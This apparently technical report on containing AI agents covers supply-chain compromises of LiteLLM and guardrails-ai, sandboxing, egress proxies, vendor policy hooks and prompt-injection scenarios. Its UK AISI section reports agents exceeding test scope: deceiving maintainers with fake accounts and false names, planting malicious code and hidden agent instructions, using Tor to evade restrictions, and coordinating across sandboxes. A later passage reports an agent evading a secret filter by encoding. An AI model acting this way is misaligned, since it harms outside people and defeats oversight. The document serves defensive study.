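A compromised library that stays loaded in the program can also read credentials in memory and tamper with the SDK's policy check. An attacker who only wants to steal needs just the credentials, so tampering is more useful to one who wants to steer the agent's actions.

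### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. It can also run as a gateway, a server that holds an organisation's model keys and forwards requests to the providers. Users install it 15–20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

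On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The public code repository remained clean, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM.

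FutureSearch, an AI company that reported the attack to PyPI, published the first analysis, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). It describes three stages. The malware first collected environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that people use to log in to other machines. It then encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Finally, if it found a Kubernetes credential, it read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster. It also tried to install the same backdoor on the local computer.

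The attacker probably got in through another compromised dependency. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and they believe a compromised copy read the pipeline's environment variables, which included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.

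Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* draws on PyPI's public download records but uses a much shorter period than PyPI's own report.

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

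The two download counts imply similar rates, roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so they differ mainly because they cover periods of different lengths. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, but FutureSearch says PyPI had already quarantined both versions by then. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure deserves more weight. LiteLLM's own estimate is 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected.

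Neither count measures the number of victims, because one build server can download the same version many times, and 1.82.7 did nothing in programs that never loaded the gateway. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through the installer `pip` as a separate compromised environment, which probably overstates the total.

People were at risk if they had installed LiteLLM without pinning its version, or had installed other software that depended on it. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and official Docker image were not affected.

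The FutureSearch engineer who found the malware had not chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, automatically started an MCP server on his laptop. The program that launched the server fetched the newest version of LiteLLM, which the attacker had uploaded six minutes earlier. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes froze the machine. FutureSearch's timeline shows that he forced a restart 17 minutes after the upload, which interrupted the malware's attempt to install itself permanently.

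The attack involved no prompt injection, and the malware ran while the server was still loading, so an SDK-level check on the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to inspect.

### A malicious release of guardrails-ai

An SDK-level check is itself a dependency, and it usually brings in other packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python framework for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, on PyPI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in an open database of malicious packages, describes malware that stole credentials, spread to every package it could access and tried to remain on the machine.

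A company that installed this version to make its agent safer would have installed the malware along with the safety software. The published accounts do not describe the malware altering any policy check, but it ran where it could have done so.

As with LiteLLM, the attacker used stolen publishing credentials. The security company Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, reports that the attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub token. The attacker used the token to start automated workflows that exposed the publishing credentials.

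The guardrails-ai maintainers found no requests from the malicious version to their own servers and no evidence of data theft through their systems. This is weak evidence that users' data was safe, because malware would normally send stolen data to the attacker's servers. They advise anyone who installed the malicious version to replace every credential their machine could access.

The release was part of a wider attack by Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more packages. It also reached Mistral AI, a French model developer. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) states that its compromised Python library, when imported, started a background process that collected credentials. The worm also affected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a small amount of credential material, according to Digital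 Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*.

Removing a malicious package may not remove the malware it installed. The security company Snyk reports that malware from an April wave of the same campaign wrote itself into Claude Code's settings file. An agent can then restart the malware even after its owner removes the package.

### Package signing

A signature on a package shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. An attestation adds a signed record of which source repository and build process produced the package. The attacker skipped LiteLLM's build process and uploaded files with a stolen credential. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, which ties uploads to a named build workflow and uses short-lived credentials, would have prevented this. It would have blocked this route if LiteLLM had also cancelled its old long-lived credentials.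 LiteLLM has since adopted the scheme and now signs its Docker images.

But an attacker can also take over the build workflow. TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript packages, was the source of the May infections at Mistral AI and OpenAI. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how developers build software, explains the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker submitted a proposed code change, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the repository's own privileges.
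2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read a publishing credential from the build machine's memory and published the malware.

The attacker released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. All had valid attestations naming the correct repository and workflow, so a user who checked these details would have accepted them.

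SLSA's third level of build security requires the build platform to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing keys. The SLSA project says a platform that met these requirements would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument is sound because the attack depended on both a shared cache and a readable credential. However, no level of build security shows that the source code is harmless. A company that verifies signatures can reject some forged packages, but it still has to contain the packages it accepts.

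### Pinned versions

Pinning means fixing the exact version of each package that a program installs. A lock file records these versions, preferably with a hash of each package so that the installer rejects a changed file. If the sales assistant had used a lock file from before 24 March, it would not have installed either malicious version of LiteLLM, and none of the later steps would have happened.

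PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed at least one of the malicious versions. A library author's lock file protects the author's own builds but not users who install the library fresh.

Pinning can also keep a compromised version in use. A team that updated its lock file during the attack would have recorded the malicious version with a correct hash, and every later build would have installed that version if a cache or private mirror still had it. Mistral AI therefore tells users to search their lock files, caches and container images for the affected version.

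A cooldown reduces this risk by making the installer ignore very recent releases. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of LiteLLM and guardrails-ai. However, FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because a code editor installed it immediately and a bug crashed the computer. If everyone waited, quieter malware might go unnoticed for longer. PyPI also works with researchers who scan new packages, so detection doesn't depend entirely on early victims. Cooldowns also delay security fixes unless the update tool exempts them, as Dependabot and Renovate do by default.

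### Credentials held outside the program

If the sales assistant had installed version 1.82.8 inside OpenShell, the malware would have found placeholders instead of the real database and mail credentials. The file restrictions would have kept it from reading SSH keys in the user's home directory. It could still have read any customer data the assistant had already fetched.

This protection works only if the company also installs the package inside a sandbox. Companies often build an agent on one machine and run it on another. FutureSearch says version 1.82.8 could run during installation, so it could steal a build server's passwords before anyone started the agent. A sandbox around only the finished agent would not prevent that theft. LiteLLM's own pipeline had a similar weakness because all its steps shared one environment. The LiteLLM developers have since released version 1.83.0 through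 a new pipeline with isolated environments.

Keeping credentials outside the agent also makes the program that holds them a better target. DeepSource's *Your AI toolchain is now an attack surface* compares compromising LiteLLM to compromising a password manager, because the gateway holds the keys to every model an organisation uses. A company that ran the gateway to keep those keys away from its agents could have lost all of them by installing the compromised version 1.82.7.

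### Separate sandboxes for tools

The MCP server on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop ran in a separate process from Cursor, but that process could read all his files. A sandbox that limited the server to the files and network destinations it needed would have left the malware much less to steal. FutureSearch instead moved the server to a remote machine. This protects users' laptops, but a malicious package could still compromise the remote machine and any data users send it.

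A separate sandbox also prevents a tool's packages from altering the policy check in the harness. But many agents use LiteLLM in the harness to call the model, so sandboxing their tools would not protect them from a compromised LiteLLM.

A tool's normal work may need different permissions at different times. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) addresses this by combining code analysis with small sandboxes inside each tool. The analysis examines a tool's code without running it and lists the effects it could have, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The developer wraps each of these operations in a sandbox, and the analysis verifies that none has been missed. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the tool's possible effects with the current policy. If the policy engine allows the call,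 it sends the sandboxes specific limits, such as "write only in the project folder".

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

- An agent saves an access key to a file and edits the user's shell settings. In the harmful version, it puts the key in the wrong folder.
- A developer works on code with a file-writing tool. In the harmful version, the code is confidential and the tool secretly reports usage data to an outside server.
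- An agent publishes a project on GitHub, including a settings file. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four arrangements.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
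| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a legitimate edit to the shell settings but let the tool send its secret report. A list of permitted destinations would probably have stopped the report, but it would not have stopped the agent from publishing the secret key, because the agent needed access to GitHub. The combined system handled this case correctly by hiding the file or cutting off the network for that one call.

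Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, which are too few to estimate how often the method works, and they call their results preliminary. They also supplied the policies, including whether the session involved sensitive data, so the test did not measure how well a system could work this out itself.

The paper's threat model assumes that the tool's developer is "negligent or confused", not malicious, so the results are less relevant to a case like LiteLLM. Most of the paper's sandboxes are thin wrappers inside the tool's own program, where hostile code could bypass them just as it could bypass an SDK-level check. The code analysis is meant to compensate by finding unwrapped operations, including those in libraries that the tool calls, so it could expose a library that had begun sending data to an unknown server.

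But the analysis starts from the functions that the agent can call, so it would probably have missed the start-up file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, which ran without any of them. The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect Python to be much harder to analyse reliably. Someone also has to prove that the server is running the code that was analysed. The researchers propose using security hardware for this, but their prototype does not include it.

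For now, a kernel-enforced sandbox around each tool's process is the safer choice against a malicious package. The Brown method could add finer rules inside that sandbox.

### What a contained library can still do

Egress control would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending its stolen data, since neither address it used belonged on an operator's allowlist. But the security company Arctic Wolf reports that the later malware, from May, could also send data out through GitHub repositories. A coding agent often needs GitHub, so its proxy may allow the connection.

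Holding the agent's GitHub credential outside the sandbox does not solve this, because the malware can bring a credential for the attacker's account. The proxy would have to reject unfamiliar credentials or restrict which repositories the agent can write to. The sales assistant has a similar problem with its mail service if no rule outside the program limits the recipients.

A compromised library can also do harm without sending anything out. If the harness uses LiteLLM to contact the model, every prompt and reply passes through it. A malicious version could change a sales total in a reply, or the recipient in a tool call, before the harness reads it. The SDK-level check would then inspect a well-formed request that the model never made, and the containment layer would detect only ordinary traffic to the model provider.

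There is no public evidence that either attack did this. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its software. The company could detect such changes by checking the report's figures against the database with a program that does not import the same library.

The containment software also has dependencies that can be compromised. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign behind the LiteLLM attack had already compromised two security products, Trivy and Checkmarx. OpenShell's supervisor, which holds the real credentials, would be an even more valuable target. Its developers can reduce the risk by pinning its packages, keeping their number small, and sharing few of them with the agent, since one malicious release of a shared package could compromise both at once.

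## When a third-party agent offers no place to attach an SDK

An organisation that cannot change an agent's code cannot build a policy check into it. The alternatives depend on what the organisation controls:

- **A closed local agent** is a vendor's program that runs on the organisation's own machines, such as a commercial coding assistant. The organisation controls the machine and the network.
- **A hosted agent**, such as ChatGPT, runs in its vendor's cloud. The organisation controls its account settings and any of its own services that it connects to the agent.
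- **An outside agent** works for someone else, such as a supplier's agent that calls the organisation's ordering service. The organisation controls only that service.

### Closed agents on the organisation's own machines

Kernel restrictions, containers, virtual machines and egress proxies all work on a closed local agent, because none of them requires its source code. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published a worked example with an unmodified copy of OpenClaw. All of the agent's web requests had to go through NGINX, a web server and proxy configured to allow only two websites, and firewall rules dropped all other outgoing traffic. The article describes a working deployment but reports no attempt to break out of it.

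A proxy can read encrypted requests only if the agent accepts the proxy's certificate. Some programs accept only certificates chosen by their developer, a technique called certificate pinning. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) lists pinning, varying protocols and frequent updates among the problems of monitoring agents through a proxy. If the agent pins its certificates, the operator has to either block the connection or let it through unread. Blocking the agent's connection to its own model is rarely practical, since the agent cannot work without the model.

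The connection to the vendor's model can also carry data out, because a coding agent normally sends the model the files it reads. A proxy that cannot read the traffic cannot tell a source file from a list of passwords. If the model can also use tools on the vendor's machines, such as web search, those tools could send the data to another site without going through the organisation's proxy. File restrictions therefore matter more for a closed local agent, because they limit which files it can read and send.

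Many closed agents now let users attach a check. The software company Speakeasy reports that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and the Copilot assistant in VS Code support hooks, which are handlers that the agent runs at set points and that can block an action. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists similar features in GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Windsurf and Cline. However, the agent's own program has to run these hooks, so they have much the same weaknesses as an SDK-level check.

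### Logs that the agent writes

Anthropic and OpenAI have built log reporting into their coding agents, so an organisation can collect logs of tool calls without decrypting traffic. But the agent's own program writes these logs, and they can be incomplete or false.

Holmwood ran Claude Code on Windows and compared three records of the same tool calls: the traffic between the program and its model, the program's own log, and the operating system's list of new processes. For a simple command, all three agreed. In other tests they did not:

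- One command contained a variable. The traffic and the log showed only the variable's name, while the operating system recorded the value that the command used.
- In one session, 27 processes started that appeared in neither the traffic nor the log. Holmwood had provoked one of them with a specially worded request. Claude Code had started the other 26 on its own, including Git commands and a search for other editors and agents on the machine.
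- A dummy tool reported success without doing anything, and the log recorded a success.
- In a copy of Claude Code that Holmwood had altered, the traffic and the log both named one file while the program wrote to another.

The last test assumes an attacker who already controls the machine, and Holmwood calls his examples contrived, so they do not show how often logs are wrong. But the 26 unlogged processes ran without an attacker. They came from the harness, not from the model's tool calls, so even an accurate log of tool calls would not include them.

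The operating system's record does not contain the user's request or show which tool call led to each process. One session with a single tool call produced about 900 process events. An organisation investigating an incident needs the agent's log to understand what the agent was trying to do, but it should rely on the operating system's record to establish which programs ran. If the vendor hosts the agent, the organisation has only the vendor's account of what happened in the vendor's cloud.

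### A hook in the vendor's cloud

For hosted agents, AARM's vendor integration puts the check inside the vendor's system but leaves the decision to the customer. Before each tool call, the vendor sends a description of the call to a policy service that the customer runs or hires. The description includes at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user and the session. The tool must not have any effect until the service answers. Errico rules out hooks that notify the customer while the tool is running.

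If the policy service does not answer in time, the vendor can refuse the call (failing closed) or let it run (failing open). Errico's specification requires vendors to offer failing closed as an option, but elsewhere it bans any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy, which would make failing closed compulsory. The stricter rule is safer for an agent with access to sensitive data, because under a fail-open setting, an attacker who could slow the policy service, perhaps with a very long document, might get a forbidden call through. But failing closed also stops the agent from using its tools whenever the policy service is down.

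Even a hook that fails closed works only if the vendor calls it every time. A vendor might add a new tool and forget to connect it to the hook, or exempt one of its own features. The customer's policy service would then receive nothing, so it could not distinguish a skipped check from an inactive agent. Errico calls this reliance on the vendor a significant trust assumption that the other three places for a check do not require.

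The customer can test part of that assumption. If a hosted assistant sends email through the customer's own mail service, every message in that service's log should match a call that the policy service approved. A message without a match means that the vendor skipped the hook, the hook failed open, or someone else used the credential. This comparison doesn't work for tools that run entirely in the vendor's cloud. Errico also advises customers to require hooks in their contracts, but a contract doesn't stop a call that the vendor fails to check.

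### Which vendors offer a hook

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, can call Defender, Microsoft's security software, before any tool, topic or knowledge action runs (Microsoft, 2026). Customers can also connect another company's product or their own server.

In an example Microsoft gives developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent enters the right address but also puts a stranger's address in the BCC field. Copilot Studio sends the conversation, earlier tool results and the planned email to the security server, which blocks the call because of the BCC address.

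The server has one second to answer. By default, Copilot Studio allows the call if the server fails, but an administrator can choose to block it. Microsoft says in its setup instructions that this choice also covers late answers, but says in a note on the same page that the agent goes ahead. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a compatible product, supports the setup instructions. A customer can test this by deliberately delaying its server's answer. The feature is still in preview, according to Microsoft, and does not cover "classic" agents, which do not use Copilot Studio's generative orchestration.

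Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced a similar feature for Claude Enterprise in August. At first, the customer's server checked users' prompts and tool results before they reached the model. This could stop a poisoned document from influencing the model, but the server could check an email tool's result only after the email was sent. Anthropic has since added a check before tools run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, also titled *Inference hooks*, an administrator has to switch this check on, and the server gives one answer for all the tool calls in a model's response. If one of three planned calls breaks a rule, the server has to refuse all three.

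The check may not cover some of Claude's built-in tools, including those that read a user's past chats and saved memory. It also excludes some features that Anthropic runs, such as automatic code reviews on GitHub. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Anthropic's developer platform do not get the hooks.

According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the customer's server has five seconds by default to respond to a check. If it doesn't respond, Anthropic allows the request unless administrators have chosen to block it. Administrators can also exempt some staff roles or check only a percentage of requests. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and allows or blocks every request, depending on the same setting, until the server recovers. Under the default setting, those requests go through unchecked, and the customer's activity feed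 doesn't list them individually.

A small configuration mistake can have the same effect. Levi (2026) points out in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* that Anthropic can send transcripts of up to 10 megabytes, while NGINX rejects anything over 1 megabyte unless someone changes the limit. Anthropic treats the rejection as a failure, so under the default setting the longest conversations go through unchecked.

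Google's nearest equivalent is Agent Gateway, which enforces policy on agents' connections to tools and to other agents, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains how the gateway can pass a request to a customer's own service, which can allow, change or block it. In one mode, the service receives only the request's headers, so it could not check an email recipient named in the body, but another mode includes the body. Google's sample settings fail open, letting the request through if the service doesn't respond within one second. The gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it, so it is closer to a network proxy than to Errico's hook.

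OpenAI's controls for ChatGPT are more limited. OpenAI says administrators can decide who may use a connected app and when ChatGPT asks before using it. Levi, who writes for a security company, found in August that ChatGPT Enterprise could export past activity but had no control that could block a request in progress. OpenAI may have added one since.

| Product | Can the customer's server block a tool call before it runs? | If the server does not answer |
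|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Yes, in preview | Allows the call by default |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes, if an administrator switches the check on | Allows the call by default |
| Google Cloud Agent Gateway | Yes, for traffic through the gateway | Allows the call in Google's sample settings |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, according to Levi in August 2026 | Not applicable |

A customer who enables one of these hooks with the default or sample settings therefore does not get the refusal on timeout that Errico wants. The hooks also support fewer responses than AARM requires. Microsoft's and Anthropic's accept only allow or block, so the customer's server cannot remove the hidden BCC address and let the rest of the email through. AARM does not yet define a common message format, so a customer with agents from several vendors must build a separate connection for each.

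### Outside agents that call the organisation's services

Suppose a supplier's agent calls the company's ordering service. The company can only decide what the service will do for whoever holds the agent's credential. It cannot inspect the agent, restrict the machine it runs on or ask its vendor for a hook.

The credential should belong to the agent alone and allow only what the supplier needs, such as reading and updating its own orders. Errico recommends issuing credentials for a single action where possible, instead of giving an agent broad, lasting permissions. In his example, an agent with write access to a database receives a false error message recommending that it delete a table, and it does so. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete tables, the database would have rejected the request, however convincing the message was.

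Rate limits restrict how much harm a valid credential can do in a given time. They should count records or money as well as requests, since one request might return a whole table. If the service held 40,000 customer records and released at most 200 a day to each supplier, copying them all would take 200 days. That would give the company time to notice, but an attacker who wanted only a few valuable records could stay under the limit. The limit should apply to the supplier as a whole, because a supplier could avoid a per-agent limit by using several agents.

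The service can hold requests for irreversible actions, such as payments or permanent deletions, until a person approves them. Waxell's *ChatGPT Work Gets App Access* describes a commercial gateway that does this for messages to outsiders, deletions and changes to permissions. The person needs a login that the agent cannot use, or the agent could approve its own request. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts so that people approved a different action from the one they were shown. The service should therefore write the prompt itself from the request it is about to carry out. Errico also warns that people who receive too many prompts stop reading them, so the company should reserve approval for a few serious actions.

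None of these controls can determine whether an outside agent is following its owner's wishes or an attacker's. They also don't restrict what the agent does with data after the service releases it.

### Moving the sales assistant to a vendor's cloud

The argument for a containment layer relied on the claim that a layer controlling a resource can refuse a call without the agent's cooperation. To test this claim, suppose the company replaces the sales assistant on its own server with a rented, hosted one that does the same job. The new assistant still queries the company's database and sends the report through the company's mail service.

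| Control | On the company's server | In the vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each tool call | The company builds it in | Only through a hook from the vendor |
| Kernel limits, container or virtual machine | The company sets them | The vendor sets them |
| Limits on outgoing connections | The company's proxy enforces them | The vendor decides |
| Independent record of processes and connections | The company can collect one | Not available to the company |
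| Database permissions and limits on records | The company sets them | The company still sets them |
| Limits on email recipients | The mail service can enforce them | The mail service can still enforce them |

The move also adds some exposure, because the company has to let the vendor's machines reach the database and the vendor now holds a credential for it.

Suppose a document with hidden instructions gets the hosted assistant to request the customer table and email it to a stranger. The database and the mail service can each refuse without relying on the vendor or the assistant. The database refuses the query if the assistant's database account can read only sales figures. If that account can also read customer records, the records reach the vendor's cloud, but the mail service can still refuse the email if it lets the assistant's account write only to the leadership team.

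But the hosted assistant may also have a web browser or a code interpreter that it could use to send the customer records to the stranger, and the data would not pass through any system the company controls. If the assistant ran on the company's own server, an egress proxy could block this connection. In the vendor's cloud, only the vendor can block it, either with its own sandbox or by calling the customer's hook first. The claim therefore holds for the database and the mail service, but containing the assistant's other connections requires the vendor's cooperation.

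The company can recover some control by putting its own tool server between the hosted assistant and the company's services. SecureAuth's *Connect Gemini Enterprise Standard/Plus to Agent Authority* describes this arrangement for Google's hosted assistant, with a policy check on every call through the server. If the server held the database and mail credentials, the vendor would need only a credential for the server. The server could also record which queries had returned personal data and then apply Errico's rule against emailing outsiders. The rule would fail if an employee connected a mailbox directly to the assistant, so administrators would have to disable such connections in the vendor's settings and trust the vendor to enforce that setting.

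The tool server cannot take back data it has already sent to the vendor, so the most reliable protection is to send less. A quarterly report usually needs only totals by product and region, so the company can give the assistant a database view that contains those totals and no customer names.

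## Harm done through actions the containment layer permits

A containment layer has to let an AI sales assistant query the database and send email, because the assistant needs both to do its job. Suppose the assistant can also read the customer table, since sales staff often ask about particular accounts. On Monday it emails a summary of regional sales to the leadership team. On Tuesday an instruction hidden in a PDF gets it to email the customer table to a stranger. On both days the same program opens an encrypted connection to the same mail service with the same credential, so a rule about connections has to allow both emails or block both.

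A proxy that decrypts the traffic narrows this semantic gap but does not close it. The proxy can read the recipient and the message, so it can refuse email to outside addresses. But if a salesperson asks the assistant to send a customer her own order history, that email also carries personal data to an outside address. The email is legitimate because the salesperson asked for it, but the request to the mail service does not include the salesperson's instruction.

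*Kairos* divides the problem into confinement, which means that nothing leaves the agent's environment until a monitor releases it, and authorization, which means that the monitor releases the right things. The paper claims to guarantee confinement even if the agent is completely hostile, but it only measures authorization, which depends on what the user wanted. Confinement alone does not stop an agent that follows an injected instruction. Such an agent is a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

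### What a rule needs to know

The earlier figures from Zheng and colleagues' survey of 1,361 rules for coding agents also give some idea of how often the semantic gap matters. The table adds an example of each kind of rule.

| What the check needs | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the agent's words or reasoning | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` in code |
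| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| A sequence of events | 16% | Data from the `.env` file must not reach the network |

Even the rules about system events can rarely be enforced as written. Excluding the 17% of rules about meaning, only 26% specify every command and file they refer to. Another 64% require knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9% depend on the current task, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval. Among rules about sequences, 95% need project or task context. An operator who writes kernel rules in advance, without reading the project or the task, can therefore cover only a small part of the policy.

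The sales assistant's most important rule is that it must not read customer data and then send it to outsiders. ActPlane's labels can enforce some rules about sequences of actions, but the assistant reads the database over the network, where ActPlane can't distinguish a query for sales totals from a query for customer names. ActPlane would have to label the assistant after any query, and because labels last for the whole session, the assistant could then never email its report. The company could avoid this by putting the customer table on a separate server, or by applying the rule in a program that can read the queries.

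### ActPlane's test on 361 tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Each task requires an unsafe side effect, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Before each task, a language model read the description and wrote rules for ActPlane to load. The model had no access to the scoring or earlier runs.

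Without ActPlane, the agent caused an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these, or 74%, which left 28. The misses were of three kinds:

- **Harmful messages.** The harm was in what the agent said, and it left no trace in files, processes or connections.
- **Harmful file contents.** The agent wrote unsafe material to a file, and ActPlane does not inspect what files contain.
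- **Changes inside a service.** The agent uploaded a file to a shared drive or changed a database record. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the change happened inside the service's own container, by a route that ActPlane did not monitor.

Zheng and colleagues do not say how many of the 28 belong to each kind. Changes inside a service matter most for the sales assistant, because nearly everything it does takes effect in the database or the mail service. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding checks that parse the services' protocols, which would make ActPlane more like a gateway.

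ActPlane also intervened in about 41 of the 255 tasks (16%) that the agent had completed safely without it. In these cases a rule matched a harmless operation that resembled a forbidden one.

The 74% figure probably overstates how well this method would work against prompt injection. In OpenAgentSafety, the task description states or implies the harmful action, so the model that writes the rules has some warning. If the sales assistant's task were "summarise this PDF", the description would contain no sign of the instruction hidden in the document. The test is a better guide to how the method handles harmful requests from users.

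### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In August 2026 UK AISI published an account of agents that attacked real people and organisations during a test, using internet access that the institute had given them. The institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran the agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, but let them use the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers that the models' developers use to block dangerous requests.

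In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a diagram from UK AISI's technical report that shows an agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent found the project by searching GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and hid instructions for coding agents in a bug report. A maintainer refused the change. An outsider who suspected the code ran it in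 an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. UK AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports, and UK AISI says none tried to. The virtual machines protected the institute's own systems but not anyone on the internet. Willison was surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing for these agents, but not surprised by the attacks, given that it had also disabled the classifiers.

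These numbers do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people. UK AISI is unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that their targets were real.

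### What an open boundary could have refused

If the agents needed the internet only to download tools, an allowlist of download sites would have stopped much of this. It would have blocked the emails, the file-transfer service that the agent used to send malicious files, and Tor, an anonymity network that it used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. GitHub itself is harder to block because it hosts many of the tools. A proxy that reads requests could let agents download code from GitHub but block requests to create accounts, bug reports or proposed changes.

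If the test really required unrestricted access, the boundary could have blocked very little. It might have blocked Tor, which few legitimate tasks need. But a malicious code change reaches GitHub as a well-formed request, just as a harmless one does. Keeping the institute's credentials from the agent would not have helped, because the agent created its own accounts. To recognise the attack, someone had to read the code and work out what it did, as the maintainer and the outsider did.

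Open internet access also let agents in separate sandboxes communicate through a site they could all write to. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

UK AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute says it already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It will also require a justification for internet access and monitor runs as they happen, so that it can block out-of-scope actions that the network controls have to permit.

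### A guard, a sandbox and a mediator

An obvious way to address the semantic gap is to combine a check that reads the agent's request with a sandbox the agent cannot bypass. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested such combinations on a task much like the sales report. A coding agent must upload a status report to an approved service, and an injected instruction tells it to include a secret in the upload.

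The "guard" checks proposed tool calls, as an SDK-level check does, and the sandbox is a containment layer. Each has information the other lacks.

| Action | Information available to the guard | Information available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path the agent gave | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path the agent gave | Whether that location is writable |
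| Send a web request | The service's name and the message | The destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network it tries to use |

A sandbox protects files better than a guard does. If the agent writes to a harmless-looking path that links to a protected file, the guard may approve the path, but the sandbox refuses to change the file. A guard is better placed to stop a leak because it receives the message, but it has to check the message's contents, and in this study its rule covered only the destination.

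Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox had no network access, so they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends requests the guard has approved. They conducted a pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300. They judged harm from the resulting files and messages rather than the controls' logs.

| Arrangement | Pilot: harmful attack runs, of 14 | Pilot: harmless runs completed, of 8 | Larger set: harmful attack runs, of 36 | Larger set: harmless runs completed, of 24 |
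|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard only | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| Both, with mediator that looks for secrets | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

On its own, the sandbox prevented all the observed harm, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. The mediator let those uploads through, along with some of the leaks, because the guard had approved the service without checking what the agent was sending. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

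The last arrangement blocked any message that contained a complete line from a secret file. In the larger set, the agent twice got past this check by sending the secret value without its variable name. In a separate test, it got past the check by encoding the secret.

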